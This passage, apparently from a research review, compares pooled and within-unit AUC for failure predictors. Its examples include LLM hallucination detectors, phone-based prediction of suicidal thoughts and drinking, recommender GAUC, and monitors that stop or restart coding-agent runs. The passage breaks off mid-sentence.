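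They took ten answers of at most 64 tokens to each factual question and tested the detectors on questions absent from the training data. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and TyDiQA-GP supplies a passage containing the answer with each question. Each cell below gives the pooled AUC, then the within-question AUC.

| Model and questions | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
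| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.775 / 0.678 | 0.854 / 0.785 | 0.878 / 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.799 / 0.827 | 0.828 / 0.819 | 0.879 / 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.796 / 0.678 | 0.891 / 0.835 | 0.892 / 0.827 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.750 / 0.759 | 0.794 / 0.805 | 0.825 / 0.813 |

On TyDiQA-GP, the three detectors did about as well within questions as in the pooled data. On TruthfulQA, HARP scored 0.10 to 0.12 lower within questions than in the pooled data, and the other two scored 0.06 to 0.07 lower. Even HARP, the weakest of the three on TruthfulQA, scored well above chance (0.5) within questions, so these detectors do more than identify questions that a model tends to get wrong.

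The exact values are less certain. The test set contained only a quarter of the questions with at least one correct answer, so it had at most about 204 mixed questions for TruthfulQA and 110 for TyDiQA-GP. HARP's within-question AUC for Llama on TruthfulQA had a standard deviation of 0.08 over five random splits.

The way the researchers produced and marked the answers may also have made the task easier. They used *beam sampling*, which builds ten answers together, drawing tokens partly at random but keeping the most probable partial answers, so the ten are not independent draws. The lower-ranked answers may be oddly worded or have unnecessary text at the end. A program marked an answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer, so two answers that gave the same fact in different words could get different marks. A detector could learn to recognize the wording that the program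 rejects. A simple check would be to compare how well the detectors and answer length alone separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

One result suggests that the detectors learn something that isn't specific to one model. Sharma and colleagues trained LOTUS on Qwen, used unmarked answers to translate Llama's features into Qwen's, and then applied LOTUS to Llama. Its within-question AUC on TruthfulQA was 0.807, compared with 0.827 for a detector trained on Llama. But the same program marked the training answers for all these detectors, so this result doesn't rule out that they learned that program's biases.

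### Scores that belong to the question

Some popular methods always have a within-question AUC of 0.5 because they produce only one score per question. *Semantic entropy*, for example, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. If every answer to the question gets that score, all same-question pairs are ties. Sharma and colleagues therefore leave such methods out of their within-question comparison. Another of these methods, which measures how much the sampled answers overlap in wording, had pooled AUCs of up to 0.729 in their tests.

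Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, sampled six answers to each question about images and sound, but evaluated confidence only in the most common one. With one marked answer per question, there are no same-question pairs to compare, so the AUC measures how well a method identifies the questions whose most common answer is wrong. This suits a system that always returns the most common answer, but it does not show whether the method could have chosen a better one from the six.

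Agreement can also give each answer its own score, the share of samples that match it. If six of ten answers are right and the other four share one mistake, the right answers score 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.4, so the within-question AUC is 1. If six answers share the mistake and four are right, the AUC is 0. If the six wrong answers are all different, each scores 0.1 and the AUC is 1 again. Agreement therefore helps identify wrong answers when the right answer is more common than any single mistake, but is misleading when one mistake is more common.

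### Matching questions on difficulty

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for difficulty without comparing answers to the same question. Its method, XConf, records a model's past tasks, the model's stated confidence in each and whether it succeeded. After a new task, XConf finds the 50 past tasks most similar in content and stated confidence, and calculates the model's success rate on them. It also shows the model some of this record and asks for a revised confidence. The final score is the average of the success rate and the revised confidence.

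The researchers tested XConf with four models on nine benchmarks, including reasoning, code and agent tasks. To check that it did more than detect difficult questions, they scored each question's difficulty by the other three models' success rate on it, then compared right and wrong answers only among questions with the same score. XConf had an average AUC of 0.79 and was above chance in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The average AUC of the model's own stated confidence was 0.05 lower.

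These figures look much better than the logit gap's 0.583, but the pairs still come from different questions. If each of the other three models either solves or fails a question, the difficulty score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so questions with the same score can still differ a lot in difficulty.

Suppose that questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that all four models have the same success rate on any given question. A run-blind predictor that knows these rates has a pooled AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. Among the questions that the other three models all solved, the success rates follow a Beta(4, 1) distribution. Within this set, the rates follow Beta(5, 1) for questions the fourth model gets right and Beta(4, 2) for those it gets wrong. A rate drawn from the first group is higher than one drawn from the second with probability 7/9, so the predictor's AUC on this set is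 0.78.

The AUC is also 0.78 for questions that none of the other three solved, and 0.74 for those that one or two of them solved. Over all matched pairs, the run-blind predictor has an AUC of 0.75. Matching lowers its AUC by only 0.08, whereas comparing answers to the same question would lower it to 0.50.

XConf's 0.79 is slightly higher than this 0.75, but the example assumes that the same questions are difficult for all the models. If they aren't, the other models' results predict the fourth model's chances less well, and matching lowers the run-blind predictor's score even less. In the extreme case where the models' success rates are unrelated, the predictor still scores 0.83 after matching.

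Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that models have different weaknesses. When they gave XConf another model's record on the same tasks, its AUC fell by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. A model's own record can show which kinds of question it gets wrong more often than other models do. This helps predict failures, but it is still information about the question, and matching on other models' results doesn't remove it.

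A model can be more confident in one attempt at a question than in another, so its stated confidence could add information about the individual answer. Leaving stated confidence out of the search for similar tasks reduced the AUC by 0.08 on reasoning tasks and 0.12 on agent tasks. But stated confidence also varies with the question, so these reductions do not establish how much it reveals about the individual answer.

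Matching would be much stricter if it estimated each question's success rate from many attempts by the same model. Among questions with equal true rates, a predictor that uses no information about the individual attempt would then score 0.5. But a researcher with that many attempts could compare answers to the same question instead.

### Which scores carry information about the answer

These results suggest that a score must cover the part of the response where the model settles on an answer. Zhou and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence, because they kept the responses and the logit gap the same and changed only which tokens they included. Bulut's probes stop after at most 512 tokens, often long before the solution ends. The hallucination detectors use every token of a short answer, including the name or date that makes it wrong.

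Even scores that use the finished output can be weak predictors of failure. The logit gap over the final answer reached only 0.633, and behavioural features of complete agent runs had within-task AUCs of 0.59 to 0.66. The hallucination detectors may do better because they are trained on marked answers, because factual questions are easier than mathematics, or because of how the researchers sampled and marked the answers. Testing a trained detector and the logit gap on the same finished mathematics solutions would separate the first explanation from the other two.

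The evidence on stated confidence is weaker because the 0.74 comes from comparing answers to different questions. Zhang and colleagues already sampled ten answers to a question for one of their comparisons. If the model also stated its confidence in each answer, they could compare its confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question.

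## What has been found when the unit is a person or a site?

When the unit is a person, most of the evidence comes from models that predict human states or behaviour, such as suicidal thoughts, drinking or clicks on advertisements. The errors in these studies are made by the predictor, not by an AI system it monitors. The studies therefore show how pooled and within-person AUCs behave when people differ, but not how often AI assistants fail their users. The predicted state or behaviour stands in for failure. In a study of drinking, for example, a day with alcohol counts as a failed run and a day without it as a successful one.

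Many of these models are meant for just-in-time interventions, in which a phone offers help when a person needs it. A model that only identifies who drinks the most cannot be used to time that help.

### Centring on the person's mean

*Just in Time or Just a Guess?* (2026), published in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, reports simulations of this problem. The simulated model had a group-level AUC of 0.82, but its mean within-person AUC was 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.13. This means it could distinguish between people but was poor at predicting when a given person needed help. In another comparison, a model with an AUC of 0.82 did worse than a simple baseline, which reached 0.96. Baselines are hard to beat when people's states rarely change, because a person's past average is then a good forecast. The simulations show that such gaps can occur, but not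 how common they are.

One remedy is *centring*, which means subtracting each person's own average from the predictor variables before training. Suppose heavy phone users have more bad days than other people, but each person uses their phone less on a bad day. A model trained on raw hours may learn that more hours mean a higher risk, and then rank each person's days in the wrong order. If it is instead trained on how far each day's hours are from the person's average, it can learn that unusually low use predicts a bad day.

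Centring also removes the information that someone is a heavy user, and that information helps in comparisons between people. In line with this, the preprint of *Just in Time or Just a Guess?* reports that centring improves within-person prediction but may reduce overall performance.

### Suicidal thoughts and phone screenshots

Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, found a smaller gap in real data. They studied 70 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour, whose phones took a screenshot every five seconds of use for 28 days. Six times a day, a survey asked about current suicidal thoughts, and any answer above the minimum counted as having them. The researchers trained a model on the first 70% of each person's surveys and tested it on the rest. They scored each survey by averaging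 the model's scores for the screenshots from the two hours before it.

The pooled AUC was 0.83 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.90). Among people whose test surveys included both outcomes, the median AUC was 0.70, and half had values between 0.60 and 0.80. The model could therefore distinguish between the same person's surveys to some extent, but less well than the pooled AUC suggests.

The researchers then replaced every score with the person's average score over the test period, which removes all information about how the score changed over time. The pooled AUC rose to 0.86. They had planned to measure the contribution of changes over time by subtracting this AUC from the original one. The result would be −0.03, even though the person-level AUCs show a real signal.

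The pooled AUC is poorly suited to detecting that signal. The test data had 381 surveys with suicidal thoughts and 742 without, and no one contributed more than 48 surveys, so fewer than 5% of the pairs that the AUC compares can come from the same person. In all the other pairs, variation in each person's scores mostly adds noise to a comparison between two people's averages.

When the researchers trained the model on half of the participants and tested it on the other half, the pooled AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance. The model may have mainly learned to recognize individuals, or the signs of suicidal thoughts may differ from person to person, which is how Jacobucci and colleagues interpret the result. They add that about 35 people per half may have been too few for the model to learn signs that people share. They report person-level AUCs only for the first test, so a within-person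 signal in the new people remains possible.

The person-level AUCs also cannot show whether the model works better for some people than for others. Their standard deviation was 0.13. Random scores would give a standard deviation of 0.18 for someone with 13 test surveys (the median), four of them positive, and 0.12 for someone with 26, nine of them positive. The model may therefore work no better for someone with an observed AUC of 0.85 than for someone with 0.60.

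### Recognizing people by their brain waves

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In *Subject Identity Confounds qEEG Emotion Recognition on DEAP and DREAMER*, Pandilova, Stojmenski and colleagues (2026) tested whether EEG can predict how pleasant and how exciting a person finds a video. They used two datasets, DEAP, in which 32 people each watched 40 music videos, and DREAMER, in which 23 people each watched 18 film clips. They cut the recordings into four-second windows, each overlapping the next by half.

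The EEG features identified which of the 32 people in DEAP a recording came from with 99.8% accuracy, so a model can recognize the person and predict that person's usual rating. To measure how well this could work alone, the researchers built a predictor that uses no EEG and scores each video by how often the same person gave high ratings in the training data. For excitement in DEAP, the EEG model had a pooled AUC of 0.710 and this identity-only predictor had 0.677, which is 84% of the EEG model's lead over 0.5. Across both ratings and both data sets, the share was between 42% and 84%. These percentages show how much identity alone could achieve, but they don't establish how much the EEG model relied on it.

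The researchers also tested the model in three increasingly strict ways. For DEAP, the AUCs were:

| Kept out of training | Pleasantness, pooled | Pleasantness, within-person | Excitement, pooled | Excitement, within-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | 0.689 | 0.651 | 0.711 | 0.622 |
| Whole videos | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.653 | 0.494 |
| Whole people | 0.500 | 0.522 | 0.484 | 0.515 |

When all of a person's data is kept out of training, the model can't learn that person's usual ratings. Those ratings help only in comparisons between people, so the pooled AUCs fell by 0.125 and 0.169. The within-person AUCs changed much less, and neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests.

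When overlapping windows of the same video were in both the training and the test data, the within-person AUCs were higher by 0.09 and 0.13, and the pooled AUCs by only about 0.06. Measuring AUC within people therefore does not prevent near-duplicates from inflating it. Similarly, if a customer sends an AI assistant the same request twice, and one session is in the training data and the other in the test data, the within-customer AUC could be too high.

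The model still recognized people after the researchers centred the features by subtracting each person's average, perhaps from how much their signals varied. Putting each person's features on a common scale helped somewhat with new people. It raised the pooled AUC from 0.493 to 0.535 for pleasantness and from 0.447 to 0.543 for excitement, but these values are still close to chance.

Another approach is to train a separate model for each person. In a comparison with one simple type of model, this raised the mean within-person AUC for pleasantness in DEAP from 0.560 to 0.652, but it brought no reliable gain for excitement or for either rating in DREAMER. About 40% of the features were related to the ratings in different directions for different people, which may explain why a shared model did so badly.

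### Drinking and the day of the week

In a study of drinking, the pooled and within-person AUCs were almost the same. For *Passive data do not improve prediction or detection of alcohol consumption*, Langener, Haddox and colleagues (2026) collected smartphone and smartwatch data from people with depression for 90 days. Their model used movement, heart rate, breathing, screen use, places visited and the weekday to detect the days on which a person drank. The pooled AUC, calculated over everyone in a test set, averaged 0.67, and the within-person AUC averaged 0.69. For predicting the next day's drinking, the averages were 0.67 and 0.68.

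Differences between people could do little to improve the model's performance, because Langener and colleagues excluded everyone who never drank or drank every day and tested the model only on people absent from the training data. They cite an earlier study that reported about 95% accuracy in predicting binge drinking but used data from the same people for training and testing. That model may have learned to distinguish frequent drinkers from infrequent ones.

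But the within-person AUC of 0.69 was barely above the mean of 0.68 for a baseline that used only the day of the week. For the next day's drinking, the baseline's AUC was 0.69, slightly higher than the full model's. The weekday is the same for everyone, so it cannot identify heavy drinkers, but it helps to rank one person's days. Comparing runs within a unit removes the effect of whatever is constant for that unit, but not the effect of things that vary, such as the weekday.

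The same thing can happen with coding agents. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) compared runs by different models on the same software issue. Knowing only which model produced each run gave a within-issue AUC of 0.72, while predictors that used the run itself reached only 0.60 to 0.61. A within-unit AUC therefore needs its own baseline, as a pooled AUC does.

The figures for individual drinkers are also unreliable. Half the participants drank on eight days or fewer, and some on only one. For someone with a single drinking day, the AUC depends entirely on how that day ranks among the others. Langener and colleagues warn that such figures may be too optimistic.

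### When the pooled AUC is too low

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?*, studied models that judge from joint angles whether someone is doing an exercise correctly. Ten healthy adults did 1,057 repetitions of squats, lunges and four other exercises, some with deliberate mistakes. With all the angles as input, the five types of classifier tested had pooled AUCs of 0.596 to 0.710 and within-person AUCs of 0.657 to 0.764. Each type's AUC was higher within people, by 0.05 to 0.08.

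About 89% of the pairs in the pooled AUC compared two different people, whose scores came from separately trained models and so may not have been comparable. To show the effect, Chen and colleagues added a different constant to the scores from each model. This changed the pooled AUCs but not the within-person AUCs. Recognizing a person probably also helped little, because the mistakes were deliberate and people may not have differed much in their share of them.

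The choice between pooled and within-person AUC affected which method looked better. Using only the joints that matter for an exercise raised the pooled AUC of a nearest-neighbour classifier by 0.055, but its within-person AUC by only 0.020. With logistic regression, the pooled AUC rose by 0.027 and the within-person AUC fell by 0.007. With ten people, all four differences are compatible with no effect. Only the gain with a support vector machine was distinguishable from zero on both measures.

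### People who drop out

People without both a failure and a success have no AUC of their own, and other within-person measures also have minimum requirements. For instance, *Ecological Assessment of Transdiagnostic Clinical Symptoms in Serious Mental Illness* (2025) correlated predicted and observed depression ratings over time, but only for people with at least five assessments. The median correlation was 0.58. These requirements can exclude a large part of a study:

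| Study | With a within-person figure | Why the rest had none |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobucci and colleagues | 39 of 64 people | 19 never reported suicidal thoughts in the test period, six always did |
| Langener and colleagues | 153 of 282 people | they never drank or drank every day |
| *Ecological Assessment of Transdiagnostic Clinical Symptoms in Serious Mental Illness* | 28 of 56 people | they had fewer than five assessments |
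| Chen and colleagues | 51 of 60 combinations of person and exercise | seven had no repetitions, two had only incorrect ones |

The screenshot study selected participants whose answers varied over the 28 days, but many of them still had only one outcome in the test period.

Training a model for each person runs into a similar limit. *Supervised machine learning to predict smoking lapses from Ecological Momentary Assessments* (2024) could build models for about twice as many people when it combined group and individual data as when it used each person's data alone.

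The average within-person AUC therefore describes only people who have had both failures and successes, and a user may not be one of them. Suppose someone has had 20 sessions with an AI assistant and none has failed. We can conclude with 95% confidence only that their failure rate is below 14%. Any warning in those sessions was a false alarm, so they provide information about the monitor's false alarm rate, but none about whether it would catch the first failure. An operator could report how often users without failures get warnings, but the within-person AUC excludes these users.

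When all of a user's sessions have failed, there are no good ones for a monitor to pick out. It would help this user to learn that the assistant works for other people but not for them, which requires a comparison between users. In the screenshot study, the six people who reported suicidal thoughts in every test survey may have needed help the most, but they had no influence on the median of 0.70.

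### Per-user AUC in recommender systems

Recommender systems choose products, posts or advertisements for each user, and their developers have used per-user AUCs for years. Each user sees only the items chosen for them, so the system has to rank those items correctly for that user. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) proposed *group AUC*, or GAUC, for advertisements on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. GAUC is the average of the AUCs for each combination of user and advertisement position, weighted by the number of views or clicks. It excludes groups with only one outcome.

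Later papers compute such averages in different ways. *MAC* (2026), a benchmark for predicting which clicks lead to a sale or another desired action, weights users by their clicks and describes GAUC as the main criterion in its developers' production system. *SAILRec* (2026) weights all users equally and calls the result UAUC. *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank* (2020) computes an AUC for each page of search results instead of each user, and leaves out the many pages without a purchase. GAUCs from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

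Industrial data in *All-domain Moveline Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024) show how far the pooled and per-user figures can diverge when developers compare models. The weakest of five models, Wide&Deep, had a pooled AUC of 0.722 and a GAUC of 0.658, and the strongest, AMEN, had 0.769 and 0.687. The gains from each model to the next were:

| Step | Gain in pooled AUC | Gain in GAUC |
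|---|---|---|
| Wide&Deep to DIN | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| DIN to SIM | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| SIM to DBA | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| DBA to AMEN | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The first step brought the largest gain in pooled AUC but the smallest in GAUC, so a team that looked only at pooled AUC would have overrated that step.

Some evidence supports preferring the per-user figure. *Enhancing Personalized Ranking With Differentiable Group AUC Optimization* (2023) reports that in practice GAUC agrees better with a model's effect on live users. But *AliExpress Learning-To-Rank* describes cases in which measures computed from past data, including GAUC, did not match the share of customers who bought something. One reason is that past data record how people responded to the old order of items, which a new model changes. A failure monitor could have the same problem if its warnings change how people use the AI system.

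Recommender systems can ignore users who never click, because there is no ranking to learn from them. The Taobao paper treats these users as a source of noise. But most of a failure monitor's users may have no failures, and any alarm they received would be false.

### AI failures for a particular user or site

Predicting clicks resembles predicting the failures of a deployed AI system, because an ignored recommendation is a kind of failure. But it is a much less clear-cut failure than a wrong refund or a broken program, and the score used to predict clicks usually comes from the recommender itself.

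In the coding-agent studies by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues, and in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, failures are clearer but there are no users. None reports how well a predictor separates good sessions from bad ones for a single customer, hospital or vehicle. The CRASH trial comes closest for sites, but its model predicted patients' deaths, not an AI system's errors.

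An operator could compute the missing within-user figure from records that include several sessions per user and a checked outcome for each session, even those that nobody complained about. The operator would also need a baseline that uses only the type of request, because request type alone could predict failures, much as the weekday predicted drinking.

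## Which decisions need within-unit discrimination, and which do not?

A decision needs within-unit discrimination when it is a choice between runs of the same unit, or between keeping one run and trying that unit again. A predictor without within-unit discrimination can still be useful for choosing between different tasks, questions or users.

| Decision | Runs to compare | AUC that fits |
|---|---|---|
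| Which tasks to attempt | one model, different tasks | cross-unit |
| Which model to give a task | same task, different models | cross-unit, only pairs that share the task |
| Which answers to review first | mostly different questions | pooled |
| Which of several attempts to keep | same model and task | within-unit |
| Whether to stop or restart a run | same model and task | within-unit, together with costs |

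The pooled AUC suits the helpdesk staff who start with the lowest-confidence responses, because it measures how often a wrong response comes before a correct one in their queue. If the system usually gets one kind of query wrong, those responses belong near the front, even if the score doesn't separate the few correct ones from the wrong ones.

Choosing a model is different, because a measure of task difficulty gives every model the same score and so doesn't help. The choice can still matter a lot. Srinivasan and colleagues report that on 7,102 issues that two agent frameworks attempted with the same Qwen3.5 model, SWE-agent solved 47.3% and OpenHands 33.2%. Using SWE-agent for everything requires no predictor, so a predictor would be worth having only if it found the issues on which OpenHands does better.

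For keeping the better of two attempts, only the within-unit AUC matters. Suppose a task has failure rate p and the within-task AUC is A. Two attempts have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). In that case a random choice is right half the time, and choosing the attempt with the lower failure score is right with probability A. The chance of success therefore rises by

p(1 − p) × (2A − 1)

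At a failure rate of 50%, a perfect predictor adds 25 percentage points, one with an AUC of 0.6 adds 5, and one that cannot distinguish between runs adds nothing.

Whether deciding to distrust a single answer requires within-unit discrimination depends on how often the system gets that question wrong. If the airline's chatbot got most questions about bereavement fares wrong, a warning on every such answer would have helped the customer. If it got one in ten wrong, the same warning would be a false alarm nine times out of ten, and only a score that differs between answers to the same question could improve on it.

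### One threshold, two Django tasks

Suppose each run's score is the failure rate of its Django task, and an operator stops every run with a score of at least 0.5. The operator stops all ten runs of django-10973, including the one that would have succeeded, and lets all ten runs of django-10914 continue, including the one that fails. This rule stops nine of the ten failures and only one of the ten successes, which would look excellent in a pooled evaluation.

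But nothing that happened in any run affected the decision. The operator could have skipped django-10973 from the start and saved all the tokens its runs used. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly point out that stopping runs at 20,000 tokens because the task is difficult filters out hard tasks only after each run has used those tokens. Changing the threshold doesn't help. At 0.05 the rule stops all 20 runs, and at 0.95 it stops none.

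### Choosing tasks under a token budget

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested how much it helps to know task difficulty by replaying recorded runs. At each step, a policy picks a task, and the simulation draws one of that task's recorded runs at random and applies its token use and outcome. The policy can't pick a solved task again. Its score is the number of tasks solved before the tokens run out.

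The simplest policy, round-robin, takes the tasks in turn. A static ranking orders them by expected success per token, highest first, using another model's success rates. Thompson sampling updates its estimates as it goes. It draws a plausible success rate for each task from what is known so far, divides it by the task's average token use, and attempts the task with the highest ratio.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 2 million tokens, round-robin solved 53.0 tasks on average. Thompson sampling, starting from the other model's results, solved 162.0, and the static ranking solved 166.6. An oracle using Qwen's own success rates solved 172.9.

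Not all of this gain comes from knowing which tasks are difficult. The better policies also used each task's average cost, calculated from all of Qwen's recorded runs, while round-robin does not use cost. Difficulty also transferred unusually well between the two models, whose success rates had a correlation of 0.86. On the OpenHands collection, Thompson sampling solved 46.1 tasks with prior information from the Llama runs and 52.5 without it. The measure also rewards solving many easy tasks, which is of little use to a company that needs one particular bug fixed.

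The researchers then added a monitor, their version of Automata, which could stop runs at turn five. They tuned its threshold on half of the 500 tasks that Laguna-XS.2 had attempted and tested it on the other half. Adding the monitor to Thompson sampling reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but every interval included zero. Stopping runs without choosing tasks led to 17.2 to 49.0 fewer solved tasks than Thompson sampling, and no more than round-robin. These results are expected from a monitor that is close to chance within tasks, so they are little evidence of how a better monitor would perform.

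### How good a monitor would have to be

To find out what a better monitor could do, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors with a chosen within-task AUC at turn five. On the Laguna runs, stopping began to help at an AUC of about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens, and about 0.84 with 10 million. When the simulated monitors made more of their errors on hard tasks, the required AUC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On the OpenHands collection, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens, and helped only at 25 million.

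The budget matters because stopping an attempt frees tokens for other tasks. Suppose every attempt takes 40,000 tokens and 10,000 have been used by the checkpoint. Stopping then leaves 30,000 for the next-best task.

With a small budget, a good policy attempts only easy tasks. Suppose the current task has a success rate of 90% and the next-best task has one of 80%. Stopping the current run frees enough tokens for three quarters of an attempt at the next-best task, which is worth an expected 0.6 solved tasks, so stopping helps only if the current run's chance of success has fallen below 60%. For an alarm to lower the odds of success that far, from 9 to 1.5, it must be six times as likely in a run that will fail as in one that will succeed.

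With a larger budget, the easy tasks run out. If the current task has a success rate of 25% and the next-best one 20%, the freed tokens would solve 0.15 tasks on average, and the alarm needs to be only 1.9 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, we can calculate the share of failing runs with a score that meets this requirement.

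| Within-task AUC | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | practically none | 0.02% |
| 0.65 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 0.84 | 28% | 60% |

A monitor with an AUC of 0.55 is nearly useless on both easy and hard tasks, because its scores are never extreme enough to justify a stop. A monitor with an AUC of 0.65 is useless on easy tasks but somewhat useful on hard ones.

The choice of tasks can have the same effect as the budget. The OpenHands collection has 6,306 tasks, and 10 million tokens are enough to attempt only a small fraction of them. The policy may therefore be able to keep to tasks that need few tokens, where stopping early saves little. For this reason, 0.84 and 0.93 are not a general standard for monitors. They also come from a policy that already chooses its tasks well, whereas an operator who must attempt every task has more failures to stop.

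### Restarting a run

Whether to restart a run depends on how its chance of success compares with that of a fresh attempt at the same task. If the run so far gives no information about its outcome, the two chances are equal, but a fresh attempt takes more work to finish because part of the current run is already done. Elapsed length alone can still justify a restart if some runs go on far longer than others. A low predicted chance of success isn't enough to justify one. A 30% chance counts in favor of restarting on a task the agent usually solves, but it is a reason to continue on django-10973, where a fresh attempt succeeds one time in ten.

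Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarts on their four combinations of framework and model. In their replay, a run that stops at 20,000 tokens gives way to another recorded attempt at the same task. Both attempts share one token limit, so with a limit of 75,000 the replacement must finish within 55,000. The learned rule restarts runs that score below the median on a model using the issue description and counts from the run. A second rule restarts the same share of runs at random. These are the success rates at the 75,000-token limit (those for random restarts follow from the differences in the paper):

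| Framework and model | Continue | Learned restart | Random restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |

In the two Qwen3.5 combinations, learned restarts beat random ones, by up to 1.98 percentage points, although the score was at chance within tasks. To explain this, the researchers split the difference in two. Let v be the value of restarting an attempt, which is the replacement's chance of success minus 1 if the original would have succeeded, or minus 0 if not. Let D be the learned rule's probability of stopping the attempt minus the random rule's. The difference in success rate is the average of D × v over all attempts, counting D as zero for attempts that end before the checkpoint. It equals

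average of D̄ × v̄ + average of (D − D̄) × (v − v̄)

where D̄ and v̄ are the averages for the attempt's task. The first part comes from stopping more runs on some tasks than on others. The second comes from picking out the worse attempts at a task.

For instance, suppose that on an easy task 80% of runs succeed if they continue and 50% if they restart, and that on a hard task the figures are 5% and 3%. Restarting half of all runs at random lowers the success rate by 15 points on the easy task and one point on the hard task, an average of eight. Restarting only the hard task's runs lowers it by two points on that task and leaves the easy task unchanged, an average of one. Never restarting would be better than either rule, but the second rule still beats the first by seven points, even though it treats all attempts at the same task alike.

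In the real data, the between-task part accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points. Across all four combinations, the within-task part was between −0.11 and 0.24 points. In the two combinations where learned restarts did worse than random ones, the between-task part was negative because using the score concentrated restarts on tasks where they did more harm.

The researchers also varied the token limit and the share of runs restarted, which gave 224 configurations of the two restart rules. In 216 of them, continuing was at least as good as restarting on both success rate and token use, and strictly better on at least one. Seven were exact ties, and in the remaining one, restarting raised the success rate by 0.0033 percentage points but used 376 more tokens per run. The 216 results are far from independent, because the configurations share the same runs and near-chance score. Part of the result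 also follows from the token limits, because with 30,000 or 50,000 tokens in total, at least 91% of runs were too long for a replacement to finish.

Continuing also did better in mathematics, where Bulut compared finishing a partly written solution with starting again at the same total number of tokens. Continuing had the higher success rate in all nine exactly matched comparisons, by a median of 0.31. But continuations of these solutions succeeded at least three times in four, so restarting had little chance of doing better.

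### Is there a right moment to restart?

Restarts could still help with a better monitor, if a run's chance of success collapses while there is enough budget left for a new attempt. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by copying an agent's state at many steps of a failed run and continuing from each copy several times. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the run's chance of success at that step. The best time to restart is when this chance falls clearly below the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed in the remaining steps.

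With Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, restarting at the measured point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, so some runs go wrong early enough for a restart to help. But finding that point took an average of 331 continuations per run, too many for a live monitor to run. Shen and colleagues also asked language models, including GPT-6 Astra, to read the full transcripts and mark the first mistake. Restarting there lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08. At 67% of the marked steps the researchers tested, the chance of success hadn't dropped.

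Restarting also helps only on certain tasks. The agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times. Restarting has no benefit on the 77 tasks the agent solved every time or the 28 it never solved. The study took its failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent solved two to six times.

### FailFast-RestartSmart

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports large savings from FailFast, a monitor built from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, FailFast saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens across four coding agents on SWE-bench Verified.

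These savings come from stopping runs without replacing them, so the agent also solves fewer tasks. For Qwen3.6-27B, the percentages in the paper imply that FailFast stopped 67 of 500 runs, 16 of which would have succeeded. The success rate would fall from 66.6% to 63.4%, and tokens per solved task would fall by about 16%. A control that stopped runs only for being long lost the same number of successes but reduced tokens per solved task by only about 7%, so FailFast must use information beyond length.

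It is less clear how much of the rest is due to task difficulty. For Qwen3.5-9B, removing the recent steps from the monitor's input lowered the share of failures caught at the 5% setting only slightly, from 39.8% to 39.0%. The loss was larger at looser settings and for Qwen3.6-27B, so the recent steps matter there. A comparison with a predictor that doesn't see the run would help. In the data of Shen and colleagues, which use the same agent framework and Qwen3.6-27B, skipping the 28 tasks that the agent never solved would avoid 19% of runs without losing any successes. Identifying those tasks requires earlier outcomes on them, which FailFast doesn't need.

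FailFast also differs from the monitors in the two October studies. It raises no alarm in the first 20 of at most 100 steps. Shen and colleagues' runs averaged 61 steps, so step 20 is about a third of the way through a typical run, and within-task signals tend to be stronger later. FailFast then checks at every step, so false alarms could add up. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue will together let 98% continue if they stop the same runs, but 96% if they stop different ones. Wang and colleagues avoid this by applying the 5% target to the whole run.

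FailFast's training includes pairs of one successful and one failed run of the same task, at similar stages. These pairs teach the monitor to separate attempts instead of tasks, but they can't be sufficient, because Srinivasan and colleagues trained a language model on such pairs in an adaptation of FailFast, and it was still at chance within tasks. Their adaptation left out another part of FailFast's training, in which the monitor learns to predict how many of the initially failing tests the current code would pass. For Qwen3.5-9B, that part raised the share of failures caught from 35.5% to 41.7% at the 5% setting, but lowered it slightly at the 25% setting.

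The biggest difference is in the restart. After an alarm, RestartSmart lets the run continue until its next edits are complete and saves the changes to the code. A fresh run then starts from the original code, without the old transcript, and can inspect, apply or discard the saved changes. A note warns the agent that they may be wrong. For Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% setting, these were the results over 500 runs (the counts again follow from percentages in the paper):

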